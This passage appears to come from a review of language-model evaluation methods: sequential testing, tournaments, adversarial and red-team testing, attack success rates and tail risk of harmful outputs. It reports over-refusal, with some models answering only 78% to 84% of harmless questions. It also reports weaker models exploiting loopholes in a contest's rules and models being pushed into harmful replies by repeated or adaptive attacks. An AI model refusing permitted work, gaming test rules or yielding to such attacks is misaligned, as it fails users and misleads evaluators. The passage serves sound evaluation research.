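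Methods that let an evaluator check the results any number of times are called anytime-valid. Khosravi and Huo's version works like a series of bets. To test the claim that A is better than B, a hypothetical gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes a quarter of their capital on each item. They win the stake if only A gets the item right, lose it if only B does, and otherwise keep it. Fourteen wins without a loss would turn 1 unit into 22.7. If A is no better than B, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. That limit covers the whole test, so the evaluator can check after every item and stop at any time.

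The actual method averages over gamblers with five different stakes and adjusts the bets for the benchmark's limited number of items. To handle many models at once, it rules out whole orderings of the models when the bets against them have grown large enough, and reports only claims that hold in every remaining ordering. In the simulation with 200 looks, it made a false claim in 1.6% of runs.

This also lets an evaluator stop testing some models sooner than others. Khosravi and Huo applied the method to stored MMLU results for 395 models to identify the top three, and needed 6.2% of the full evaluation. When they included only the twenty highest-scoring models, they needed 31%.

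The smaller percentage represents more testing. Testing 6.2% of 395 models' answers is equivalent to about 24 complete runs of MMLU, while testing 31% of twenty models' answers is equivalent to about six. The percentage is low for the large group because most of its models are so far from the top three that a few hundred questions rule them out. Closely matched models still need a long test. Halfway through MMLU, the method had established the order of only half of the pairs among the top twenty, and halfway through ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, it had established practically none.

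The guarantee covers only the benchmark as given. If A's lead depends on labelling the options with letters instead of digits, the method will still confirm that lead with high confidence. A model's results can also change between runs of the same test. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, developed a similar method for repeated runs. They tested ten models on GSM8K 20 times, and in nine of those runs the ranking differed from the ranking over all 20. All the reversals were among three closely matched models. Their method established the order of 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs and left the other four undecided.

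Khosravi and Huo's guarantee requires questions to be asked in random order, so it doesn't cover tests like ATLAS that choose each question based on earlier answers. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) combines adaptive choice with an anytime-valid estimate of one model's accuracy, using earlier models' results to predict which questions will be most useful. In its preliminary experiments, choosing questions at random sometimes worked better. Adaptive choice loses its advantage when the predictions don't fit the new model or when the method concentrates too heavily on a few questions.

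### Stopping before a rare event

Evaluators can also save work on repeated attempts at the same items. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes software that stops testing when the likely range of a score is narrow enough, whichever model is ahead. It doesn't need item parameters, so it works on new benchmarks. In nine trials of about 200 items with ten attempts each, it cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97%, and the final scores differed from the full results by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

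Pilditch warns that stopping early can miss rare but important events. The shortest of the nine trials stopped after 54 attempts. If a model does something on 1% of attempts, independently each time, an evaluator who stops after 54 has a 58% chance of never seeing it. After 2,000 attempts, the chance of missing it is practically zero.

When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the software treats the range as five times wider than it is, so it keeps testing for longer. This safeguard protects against missing a dangerous skill that a model shows only occasionally, but not against missing rare failures by a model that succeeds 99% of the time, unless the evaluator scores each failure as the event to be detected. The nine trials didn't test the safeguard because the lowest success rate was about 5%, but Pilditch checked it separately.

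### A tournament built from old scores

In *LLM Swiss Round*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a tournament for diagnosis rather than to save work. They argue that the weights in any average are arbitrary, and that a plain average lets an advanced strength offset a basic weakness. In their example, a model that scores 0 for following instructions and 100 for reasoning averages 50, but is useless for a task in which it must understand the instructions first.

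The researchers took the scores of 29 models on 38 benchmarks and arranged the benchmarks into 12 rounds, from general knowledge and instruction following to programming, tool use and factual accuracy. A tournament then runs as follows:

1. In each round, pair models at random with others that have the same number of wins.
2. Give one win to the model with the better score in that round. A model without an opponent gets nothing.
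3. Remove a set number of models, T, at random from those with the fewest wins.
4. Repeat for all 12 rounds.

Liu and colleagues simulated 100,000 tournaments and ranked the models by their average number of wins. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 (high) and two settings of GPT-5 formed the top group, followed by the reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Qwen3-Max led the third group.

No model answered new questions during these tournaments. Stored scores already determined the result of every possible match, so losing in round 3 could not affect how well a model did in round 4. Swiss pairing saves work when each comparison needs a new verdict, as it did for the model judges described earlier, but here even a full round-robin would have needed no new answers or verdicts.

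The order of the benchmarks also acts as a subjective weight in the tournament. Suppose four models compete on two benchmarks, X and Y, without elimination. The last two columns give each model's average number of wins over all possible pairings.

| Model | Place on X | Place on Y | Wins if X comes first | Wins if Y comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 4th | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1.33 | 0.67 |
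| C | 3rd | 2nd | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| D | 4th | 1st | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In a round-robin over both benchmarks, all four models would tie with three wins each. In the Swiss tournament, B comes first and C last if X is played first, and they swap places if Y is played first. With X first, B usually wins and then meets A, the weakest model on Y. C usually loses and then meets D, the strongest on Y.

Elimination makes the early rounds count for more. If T is 2, a model that loses in the first round has a 2 in 15 chance of missing the other 11 rounds. A model that loses in the last round, on factual accuracy, gives up only one win. Liu and colleagues accept that early benchmarks carry more weight and defend the order as a progression from basic to advanced skills. That order is a judgement, though a reasonable one for some uses. The grouping of benchmarks is also a judgement, since five knowledge tests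 share the first round while a single test of tool use has its own round.

Because only wins count, a lead of a tenth of a point is worth as much as a lead of fifty. Liu and colleagues present this as a strength. To simulate a technical fault, they set Qwen3-Max's scores to zero on both tests of basic instruction following, and its rank hardly moved. Under a simple average, it would have fallen to 12th. When they also set two mathematics scores to zero, it fell to 10th, rather than 19th under the average. But the method can't distinguish a technical fault from a real inability to follow instructions. With those zeros, Qwen3-Max closely resembles the researchers' own example of a useless model, yet the tournament penalised it less than the average did.

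The failure-sensitivity analysis measures how many wins a model loses per extra elimination as T rises from 0 to 2. Liu and colleagues call models that score well and lose few wins "robust generalists", and models that score well but lose many, such as Qwen3-235B and Qwen-Plus, "aggressive specialists". The six models they call generalists are also the six in the top two groups. Strong models seldom have the fewest wins, so they run little risk of elimination, and the measure partly repeats the ranking. It can also miss a weakness that appears only in a late round, when a model already has enough wins to be safe.

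Liu and colleagues have not yet compared the ranking with failures in real use, which they suggest as future work. They applied the method within single benchmarks, sorting the questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from easiest to hardest and using each level of difficulty as a round. The Kimi models lost many wins under elimination, which the researchers attribute to weaker results on easy questions. Each model's accuracy on the easiest questions would show this weakness directly, including how many percentage points it amounted to.

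## What do adversarial tests reveal, and what does their failure rate mean?

An adversarial test picks questions to make a model fail, unlike an adaptive test, which picks questions near the model's level to estimate its ability. Evaluators can write a fixed set of hard inputs for every model, run a search that changes its inputs according to the model's replies, or use one model to try to make another fail. A fixed set is still a static benchmark and is adversarial only in how its questions were chosen.

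Dynabench, a research platform that Douwe Kiela and colleagues described in 2021, was an early attempt to have people search for a model's failures. Participants tried to write questions that a current model got wrong but other people could answer. The researchers turned the successful questions into new test sets and could repeat the process with a stronger model.

A test made of questions written to make a particular model fail is biased against that model. Suppose two models each fail 20% of questions, and their failures are unrelated. On a set containing only the questions the first model failed, the first scores 0% and the second 80%, although they are equally good.

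### Do hostile questions test competence better?

Some critics of benchmarks argue that adversarial inputs test general competence better than ordinary benchmark questions do. Developers tune models to well-known benchmarks, and models can learn superficial cues that happen to correlate with the right answers, so a high score doesn't distinguish a competent model from one that relies on shortcuts. Testers can tell the two apart with inputs that remove the cues but leave the problem intact.

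A hypothetical model that calls an argument valid if it contains the word "all" would score 90% on a benchmark where this cue gives the right verdict for 90% of the arguments. An adversarial set made up of the exceptions would expose the flaw hidden by that average, because the model would score 0% on it.

But the 0% score is as incomplete as the 90% score. The model would still give the right verdict nine times in ten on arguments like those in the benchmark, and an evaluator who saw only the hostile set couldn't tell it from a model that is always wrong. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof", producing examples of bad behaviour without measuring how often it occurs. One clear failure refutes the claim that a model never makes a certain mistake, but an evaluator needs a sample of ordinary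 use to find out how common the mistake is.

### A fixed set of false statements

*AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 400 questions about health, finance and law. Each question follows a confidently stated falsehood. A model passes if a reader would realise from its reply that the statement was false. GPT-5-mini judged the replies, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 90% to 95% of a sample of one fifth of the questions.

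| Model | Passed, all replies | Passed, after removing invalid replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 78.2% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.5% | 76.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.0% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.3% | 85.5% |

Which model leads depends on how invalid replies are handled, such as blank ones or ones that only repeat the question. GPT-5 leads if these count as failures. The last column instead excludes the affected questions for all models, which puts Qwen3-Next-80B first. The published percentages imply that only about 225 of the 400 questions remained and that Qwen3-Next-80B led by about eight questions, which could be chance.

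It is defensible either to count invalid replies as failures or to exclude them. A blank reply corrects nothing, so it is a failure for someone relying on the answer. But some replies were invalid because of a fault in the harness, which used the wrong chat format for the model.

A model can fail this test by leaving a false claim unchallenged, even if it answers the question correctly. For example, one finance question that all six models failed makes a false claim about one financial ratio and then asks about another. Szelestey and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B's replies contained an average of 7.70 correct facts when the questions included false statements and 7.65 when they didn't. Leaving a falsehood unchallenged is a real weakness in a medical or legal adviser, but here it didn't generally come with less accurate information in the rest of the reply.

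GPT-5's high score also needs caution, because GPT-5 supplied or reworded the factual statements the researchers used to build the items. It may have had an advantage even though people checked them.

### Replaying cases and adapting them

A fixed set of test cases can miss a weakness that appears only in a slightly different situation. *CART* (Zhang, Lv et al., 2026) compares replaying stored test cases with adapting them during testing. In its system, a challenger model writes a test, the target model responds, and a judge model decides whether the target failed. The software uses the results so far to choose what to test next.

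The software chooses which category of risk to test partly at random. For a category with n tests and f failures so far, it draws a number from a distribution with mean (f + 1)/(n + 2), and it usually tests the category with the highest draw. An untested category has a mean of 0.5. After ten tests, the mean is 0.58 for a category with six failures and 0.08 for one with none. The software therefore continues to test categories with few results but runs most of its tests where the target fails.

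The overall failure rate therefore depends on how the search divides its tests. Suppose a model fails 40% of tests in one category and 2% in another. Dividing the tests equally gives a 21% failure rate, while putting 90% of them in the weaker category gives 36%. Zhang and colleagues say that their rates describe what the tests discovered and do not estimate how often failures occur in real use.

The tests covered seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They drew on 4,090 stored cases in three groups: 76 from security frameworks and similar sources, 760 from published benchmarks of harmful requests and tasks, and 3,254 for agents. In the two larger groups, adaptive testing produced a higher failure rate than replaying the stored cases for every model. The gap was widest for agents, where replay found almost no failures. According to the abstract, adaptive testing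 also found more failures for every model in the group of 76, but according to the detailed results it only "usually" did.

Only part of the gain comes from learning where a model is weak. Replay sends the stored case unchanged, while the adapted tests use a strong model to rewrite it, so the comparison also includes the effect of rewriting. The subject of the tests changed too. In the group of 760, the adapted tests covered hallucination, excessive refusal and false claims about a model's own identity, which had some of the highest failure rates, while attempts to get past a model's refusals had one of the lowest.

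The researchers had results for all seven models under both methods for only three abilities. In 8 of those 21 comparisons, the average risk score was lower with adaptive testing. A clearer experiment would have the challenger rewrite each case once without seeing earlier results, and would compare the two methods on the same kinds of failure.

A further experiment shows how much the failure rate depends on the challenger. Zhang and colleagues kept Kimi K2.6 as the target and tried every pairing of seven challengers with seven judges on the 76 cases.

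| Challenger | Kimi K2.6's average failure rate | Range across judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.8% | 27.7% to 77.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.8% | 12.3% to 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3% | 16.7% to 34.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.1% | 15.0% to 28.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 9.7% to 27.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 13.3% | 9.3% to 21.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% | 8.1% to 22.0% |
| None (replay) | 2.9% | 0% to 5.5% |

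The same target's failure rate on the adaptive tests ranged from 8.1% to 77.0% across combinations of challenger and judge. The challenger accounted for 73.9% of the variation and the judge for 5.6%. The rest came from particular pairings of the two and from chance. The judge's verdicts also guide the search, so the judges did not all mark the same replies.

Six other models reviewed 282 cases from a run in which Kimi K2.6 was challenger, target and judge. They largely agreed with its verdicts on what counted as a failure, but agreed less on how serious the failures were. This gives some reassurance about the judging, although the check didn't cover the runs with the highest failure rates.

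### When can attack success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare different quantities. A difference between two systems' rates reflects their safety only if the evaluator uses the same population of requests, number of attempts per request and rule for success for both, and the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on both.

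The failure rate can depend greatly on the number of attempts. If a harmful reply counts as a "success", the chance of at least one in k attempts is pass@k from the section on multi-step tasks. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply, pass@k is 1% for one attempt, 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% for 100 and 98% for 392.

A published comparison reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. For each request, the new attack's result was selected from 392 replies, while the older attack had only one reply. The difference in rates therefore doesn't show that the new attack is better.

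Repeating an unaltered request can succeed about as often as a purpose-built attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of 160 unaltered requests 50 times, 83% of the requests produced at least one reply that was judged a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 purpose-built attacks on that model had a success rate of 88% with about as many attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough.

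An average success rate per attempt doesn't determine pass@k, so evaluators need to keep the results for each request. If every request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, about 63% of requests will succeed at least once in 100 attempts. If 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, that share stays at 1%.

The requests in an adversarial test may not be harmful. Ten of the 160 requests were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, be borderline in seven, and be clearly acceptable in two. A high attack success rate on such a set mostly shows that models answer permissible questions.

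Using the same judge for two systems isn't enough if it makes more mistakes on one of them. Let a be the true share of harmful replies, t the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. On average,

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both produce harmful replies half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates of harmful replies are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. For the second system, it catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones.

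If people check a sample of replies from each system to estimate t and f, the evaluator can reverse the calculation:

a = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

This gives 50% for both systems. The correction becomes unreliable when failures are rare. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, about 99% of the flagged replies are false alarms. A small error in f can then change the corrected failure rate by more than the true rate itself.

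### Failures too rare to see

If a model fails on average once in 10,000 replies, a test of 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance of containing no failures, yet a million replies from the deployed model would contain about 100. With 95% confidence, 1,000 independent replies without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such replies.

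Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often testing a single reply per request misses harmful output. They sent each of 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models, once with randomness turned off and 10,000 times with it on. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one reply the judge considered harmful.

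| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B look equally safe when judged on one reply but differ by ten points after 10,000 replies. An evaluator choosing between them for a service with millions of users would need the comparison at 10,000 replies.

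The last column is also sensitive to mistakes by the judge, which had 10,000 chances per request to flag a harmless reply. Even if every reply were harmless, a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as having produced harm. For Olmo 3, a rate of about two in 100,000 could explain the whole 17.9%. The judge's actual rate may have been lower, but a normal check of a few hundred verdicts couldn't confirm that.

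Taking 10,000 replies to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They draw replies from an altered version of the model that produces harmful ones more often. Each harmful reply then gets a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of replies, with harmless replies counting as zero. Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful reply once in 10,000 replies and the altered version gives it once in ten. Its weight is 0.001. Among 500 replies from the altered version, about 50 will be harmful, and 50 × 0.001 / 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would usually contain no harmful ones.

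In their experiments, this method matched the results of direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The check against direct sampling is weakest for the rarest failures. If a model fails in one of every 10,000 replies on average, a direct sample of 10,000 will contain no failures 37% of the time. The method also requires the original model's probability for each reply and a suitable altered version of that model, so outside evaluators usually can't apply it to commercial models.

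Even a precise estimate applies only to the exact request tested. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even without hostile intent, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. They therefore also use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or severe results, to predict the average and worst risk on unseen requests.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows that one use of that theory, estimating the tail index, can easily mislead. The tail index describes how quickly results become rarer as they become more severe. In principle, two models could have the same average toxicity, and the same average among their worst tenth of replies, but differ in how extreme their very worst replies get.

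Zhou looked for such a difference among four open-weight models, using 30,000 prompts for each, and the data supported none. A pilot with 2,000 prompts had seemed more promising. Adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to change its tail index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the change shrank to 0.009. The pilot estimate used only the most toxic 5% of replies, or 100 per condition. The standard error of the difference between two tail indices is roughly

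(1 + average tail index) × √(2/n)

where n is the number of replies in each tail. For the pilot this comes to about 0.26, so a gap of 0.28 was unremarkable. A standard check had found that the statistical model fitted the pilot data well, which didn't help, because a good fit to 100 replies can still give a very imprecise estimate.

The negative result covers one set of toxicity prompts and two ways of scoring the replies. It doesn't contradict the estimates by Angell and colleagues, because they measure something different: how often a given request produces harm. The result is a reason to require large samples for predictions of the worst case from the shape of a distribution's tail.

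### What does passing an audit show?

An auditor who searches for weak spots and stops on finding one may mistake a run of chance errors for a real weakness. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, address this problem with the betting approach from the previous section. They test the claim that a system meets a required accuracy on every group of inputs that makes up at least 5% of its use. The auditor may change the group under test at any time and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough.

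Suppose the required accuracy is 80% and the auditor bets that a group's accuracy is 60%. Each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's capital by 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each right answer by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Seven wrong answers and six right ones would turn 1 unit into 22.8, which passes the same threshold of 20 as before, so the auditor would reject the claim. An auditor who tests the group where the model is weak can therefore detect a severe weakness from very few answers.

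Zhou and colleagues tested auditors by adding simulated weaknesses in chemistry to a system answering GPQA questions. An auditor that already knew the weak spot needed about 15 to 25 observations, and auditors that had to learn where to look generally needed more. In a second experiment, the system extracted social information from clinical notes. It agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, above the required 83%, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without knowing the labels.

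The method can also pass a system, but a pass needs more careful interpretation than a failure. A system passes when the method rejects the auditor's claim that the search will find a weak group. In the chemistry experiment, auditors with a less effective search often passed systems that had a weakness. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass eventually certifies the whole system only if the auditor's strategy is sure to find any weak group that exists. Even then, the guarantee covers only accuracy in groups above the 5% minimum, so it does not rule out a disastrous reply that occurs once in 10,000 times.

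### Does winning a contest show robustness?

Contests between models let the difficulty rise with the opponent's skill. In *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial*, Chen, Zhang and Zhai (2026) ran an elimination tournament called Squid Game 20 times with 52 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

| Level | Task | Average number of models entering | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
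| 1 | Continue a long task but stop correctly when interrupted | 52 | 35.1% |
| 2 | Rewrite a program so that it still passes its tests | 18.3 | 65.8% |
| 3 | Debate in teams of three | 12.1 | 80.2% |
| 4 | Set questions for an opponent and answer theirs | 9.7 | 91.3% |
| 5 | Find a safe path, learning from others' mistakes | 8.8 | 41.8% |
| 6 | Make an opponent break its safety rules, or resist | 3.7 | 27.1% |

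The tournament's first two levels test each model alone and eliminate about 40 of the 52 before they face an opponent. Only three or four models reach the level that directly tests resistance to attack, so the tournament provides hardly any evidence about how well the others would resist.

Survival also depends on things other than a model's own robustness. Researchers assign the debating teams at random, so a strong model can be eliminated because of weak teammates. At level 5, the first model to cross has to guess which of two panels is safe at each step. Some weaker models passed level 1 by exploiting loopholes in its rules. o3-mini reached level 5 in 18 of the 20 tournaments, while the larger o3 did so in only five. Chen and colleagues suggest that breaking off a long task may be harder for larger models, but they didn't test this explanation.

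The order of the levels also affects the results. In small trials with five different orders, the survival rate on the interruption task ranged from 17.6% to 77.3%, depending on the task's position and which models were left. In one order, no model survived the fifth round, so there was no winner.

The contest results correlated at only 0.37 with Chatbot Arena scores. Chen and colleagues take this and similar results as a sign that performance under dynamic conditions is largely separate from what other benchmarks measure. They may be right, but luck in the draw would also lower the correlation, and they did not report how well results from one half of the tournaments predicted results from the other.

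Attack and defence are also different skills. At level 4, nearly all models were better at answering their opponents' questions than at setting questions their opponents couldn't answer. A model can win the final by attacking well or by resisting attacks, but only its resistance is evidence that it is hard to break. To measure resistance, an evaluator could drop the eliminations, have the same attackers make the same number of attempts against every model, and report how often each model fails.

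## Do the other formats rank models differently, and what is the case for static benchmarks?

Two tests can rank models in the same order but produce very different scores. If three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on one test and 60%, 50% and 40% on another, the rank correlation is perfect, although every score is 30 points lower on the second test. Someone who wants the best of the three would choose the same model either way, but someone who needs a success rate of at least 80% would have two candidates after the first test and none after the second.

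Studies that compare formats mostly report how closely their model rankings agree. Agreement was high when Lunardi and colleagues paraphrased benchmark questions, and low between the Squid Game contests and Arena. Such results are easier to interpret when only one thing changes. Levtsov and Ustalov changed only how scores were calculated. Another approach is to keep a static benchmark's subject but replace its questions.

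### Do fresh questions give the same ranking?

*SSP-Bench* took this approach with aiXamine, a static leaderboard, and covered four areas: safety (refusing harmful requests), hallucination (avoiding false answers), over-refusal (answering harmless questions that sound dangerous) and privacy (withholding personal details found in a document).

Their software wrote new questions from outside material, such as Wikipedia articles and records of real AI incidents. It kept difficult questions that separated a panel of models well. The researchers then tested 24 other models. They also generated each test three times, which shows how closely two fresh versions agree. The table gives Kendall's tau for both comparisons.

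| Area | Static and fresh | Two fresh versions | Change in models' scores, static to fresh, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −0.02 | 0.93 | −42 to +14 |
| Safety, static refusal tests only | 0.67 | 0.93 | not reported |
| Hallucination | 0.57 | 0.74 | +9 to +29 |
| Over-refusal | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0 to +16 |
| Privacy | 0.49 | 0.96 | −53 to −17 |

(The paper doesn't report a correlation for privacy, so the 0.49 is calculated from its published scores.)

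For hallucination, the correlation was only 0.57, but even two fresh versions correlated with each other at only 0.74. Many models scored so closely on the fresh questions that any new set would reorder some of them. Scores changed more clearly than rankings, with every model scoring higher on the fresh questions.

The fresh versions of the privacy test agreed almost perfectly with each other, so chance can't explain why they disagreed with the static test. The type of request probably matters. On average, models leaked personal details in 15% of cases when they played a database agent with a strict privacy policy, and in 94% when the prompt asked them to paraphrase a record, though someone who asks for a paraphrase may want the names kept. A different mix of requests would change the scores and perhaps the ranking.

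As with adversarial tests, the fresh scores don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use.

### Why did the safety rankings disagree?

aiXamine's safety score averages nine tests. Seven check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two use software to look for harmful language in its replies. The researchers call this construct mixing, because the average combines two different kinds of behaviour. When they used only the seven refusal tests, the correlation with the fresh ranking rose from about zero to 0.67.

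Two of the nine tests can affect the ranking more than the other seven if most models have similar scores on those seven. A model that scores 42% instead of 100% on one test loses 6.4 points from its average, nearly half of the 14-point gap between the best and worst models. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored about 42% on one of the language tests, although they refused 98% to 99% of the fresh harmful requests.

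The Qwen 3.5 family also accounts for much of the near-zero correlation. Its five models took the bottom five places on the static test and places between third and sixth on the fresh one. The published scores for all 24 models give a correlation of about −0.10, which rises to about 0.26 without the Qwen 3.5 models. Construct mixing is still a reasonable explanation, but the size of its effect depends heavily on which models are included.

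The researchers say that HELM Safety, another static leaderboard, has the same problem. But for the ten models on both tests, HELM's overall score agreed slightly better with the fresh ranking (0.60) than the average of its refusal tests did (0.51). One of those refusal tests penalises models for refusing harmless requests, and it correlated negatively with the fresh ranking.

A model can rank high on safety because it refuses too much. The Qwen 3.5 models answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless questions in the fresh over-refusal test.

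The choice of judge can greatly change models' scores without changing their ranking much. Two model judges marked the same safety replies and ranked the models similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.87. But their average safe rates were 75% and 96%, and for Llama 3.3 70B they were 26% and 86%. The paper's main results also give Gemma 3 27B a safe rate of 85.5%, while this comparison gives it 13.5% under what should be the same judge. A buyer could not use these figures to decide whether a model is safe enough.

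### Thirty months of fresh questions

*LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 60 models over 30 months with a private bank of more than 220,000 questions based on Chinese university exams. Each run used 1,000 questions drawn at random, and GPT-4o marked each answer from 0 to 3. Repeated draws ranked the models in the same order, so the questions in a test can change while the ranking stays stable.

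The researchers also conclude that static benchmarks rank models differently because the models have already seen the questions, but their evidence is weak. They compared their ranking of only six models with the rankings from two static tests, C-Eval and AGIEval, and reported correlations of 0.66 to 0.71. With six models, correlations in that range are compatible with anything from no agreement to almost perfect agreement. The ranks they list instead give correlations of 0.60 for C-Eval and 0.89 for AGIEval, so the AGIEval ranking was close to their own.

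To look for leaks, Zhang and colleagues removed parts of questions and had models fill the gaps. Six models correctly filled an average of 109 gaps on C-Eval and 82 on the private bank. The difference is consistent with some leakage, but the missing parts of C-Eval questions may also have been easier to guess. Zhang and colleagues say the two models that C-Eval ranked too high filled the most gaps. But in their figures, DeepSeek-V3 filled the second most gaps on C-Eval, and C-Eval ranked it two places lower than their test did.

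Fresh questions also didn't prevent saturation, where scores get so close to the maximum that a test no longer distinguishes between good models. Leading models scored around 90%, with the best at 93.7%. The whole question bank is also now public, so later models could train on it.

### Does one general ability explain most scores?

If different benchmarks ranked models in much the same order, the choice of test would matter less. Researchers often examine this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the share captured by this first component is

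share = [1 + (k − 1) × r] / k

Five unrelated benchmarks would give 20%, and five that correlate at 0.875 would give 90%.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Larger collections give lower figures. The share was 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026). It was about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used benchmarks created since 2023, and 39% in *CogBattery* (2026), which compared models and people on cognitive tasks.

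Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one earlier analysis that found three factors, the largest of which explained 33% of the variation. Another analysis found two factors, a general one that explained 66% and a narrower one.

Some of the agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Krakauer points out that early models do badly at everything and later ones do well at everything, which raises the correlations. Models also train on overlapping data, and developers optimise them for well-known benchmarks. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for the newest group. That group had only four models, so the fall is weak evidence that models are becoming more specialised.

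Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI warns that long time spans with sparse data raise such correlations.

As with the MMLU subjects, a strong general factor isn't enough to rank closely matched models. If the factor explained 70% of the variation in scores on a benchmark, two models with equal general ability would still typically differ on that benchmark by √(2 × 0.3), or 0.77 standard deviations. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a single factor on a public leaderboard, but cautions that its ability scores, with a reliability of 0.789, are too imprecise for high-stakes decisions.

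Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for why scores rise together: a "deep" one, where one ability underlies many tasks, and a "contingent" one, where developers improve many separate skills at once. It found a weaker second component that set Claude models apart, with better results on agent tasks and worse ones on vision and some mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. If that explanation is right, a high average is weak evidence of how well a model will do on an unusual task that no developer has trained for.

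### What do fixed questions make possible?

Giving every model the same questions makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose model A gets 80% of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 82%. If they answered different random sets, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If they answered the same set, and exactly one model was right on 10% of the questions, the standard error would be 1.0 point. The two-point gap would then be twice its standard error, which is roughly the usual threshold for significance.

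Fixed questions also help a developer check an update. Suppose the old and new versions of a model both score 80%, but 40 answers change from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. The developer can read the 40 new failures and rerun the old version to see how many answers change by chance. Arena visitors write new prompts every day, so their votes alone don't allow this check.

Outsiders can also audit a fixed test. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by having engineers examine individual problems. Fixed tests let researchers compare models released years apart. Epoch AI calculates its Epoch Capabilities Index from many benchmarks, which extends such comparisons beyond the point where any single benchmark saturates.

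Static benchmarks are also cheaper to score. Testing 20 models on 500 prompts produces 10,000 answers, which software can mark almost for free if there is an answer key. Comparing all 190 pairs of models on every prompt, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, also requires 190 × 500 × 2 = 190,000 judgements. Adding a 21st model takes 500 more answers in either format, but the pairwise version also needs 20,000 more judgements. Using one of the original 20 models as a fixed baseline and comparing the other 19 only with it would reduce the original total to 19,000, though the ranking could then depend on the choice of baseline. Open-ended answers need a judge in a static test too, but scoring each one separately takes only 10,000 judgements.

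### When is a fixed test no longer worth repeating?

Critics can reply that comparable scores are of little use if the test is saturated, leaked or far from real use. If two models get 495 and 496 questions right out of 500, testing them under identical conditions can't show which is better. If only one of them trained on the answers, the conditions weren't identical. A shop can't learn from a repeatable score on exam questions whether an agent can process refunds.

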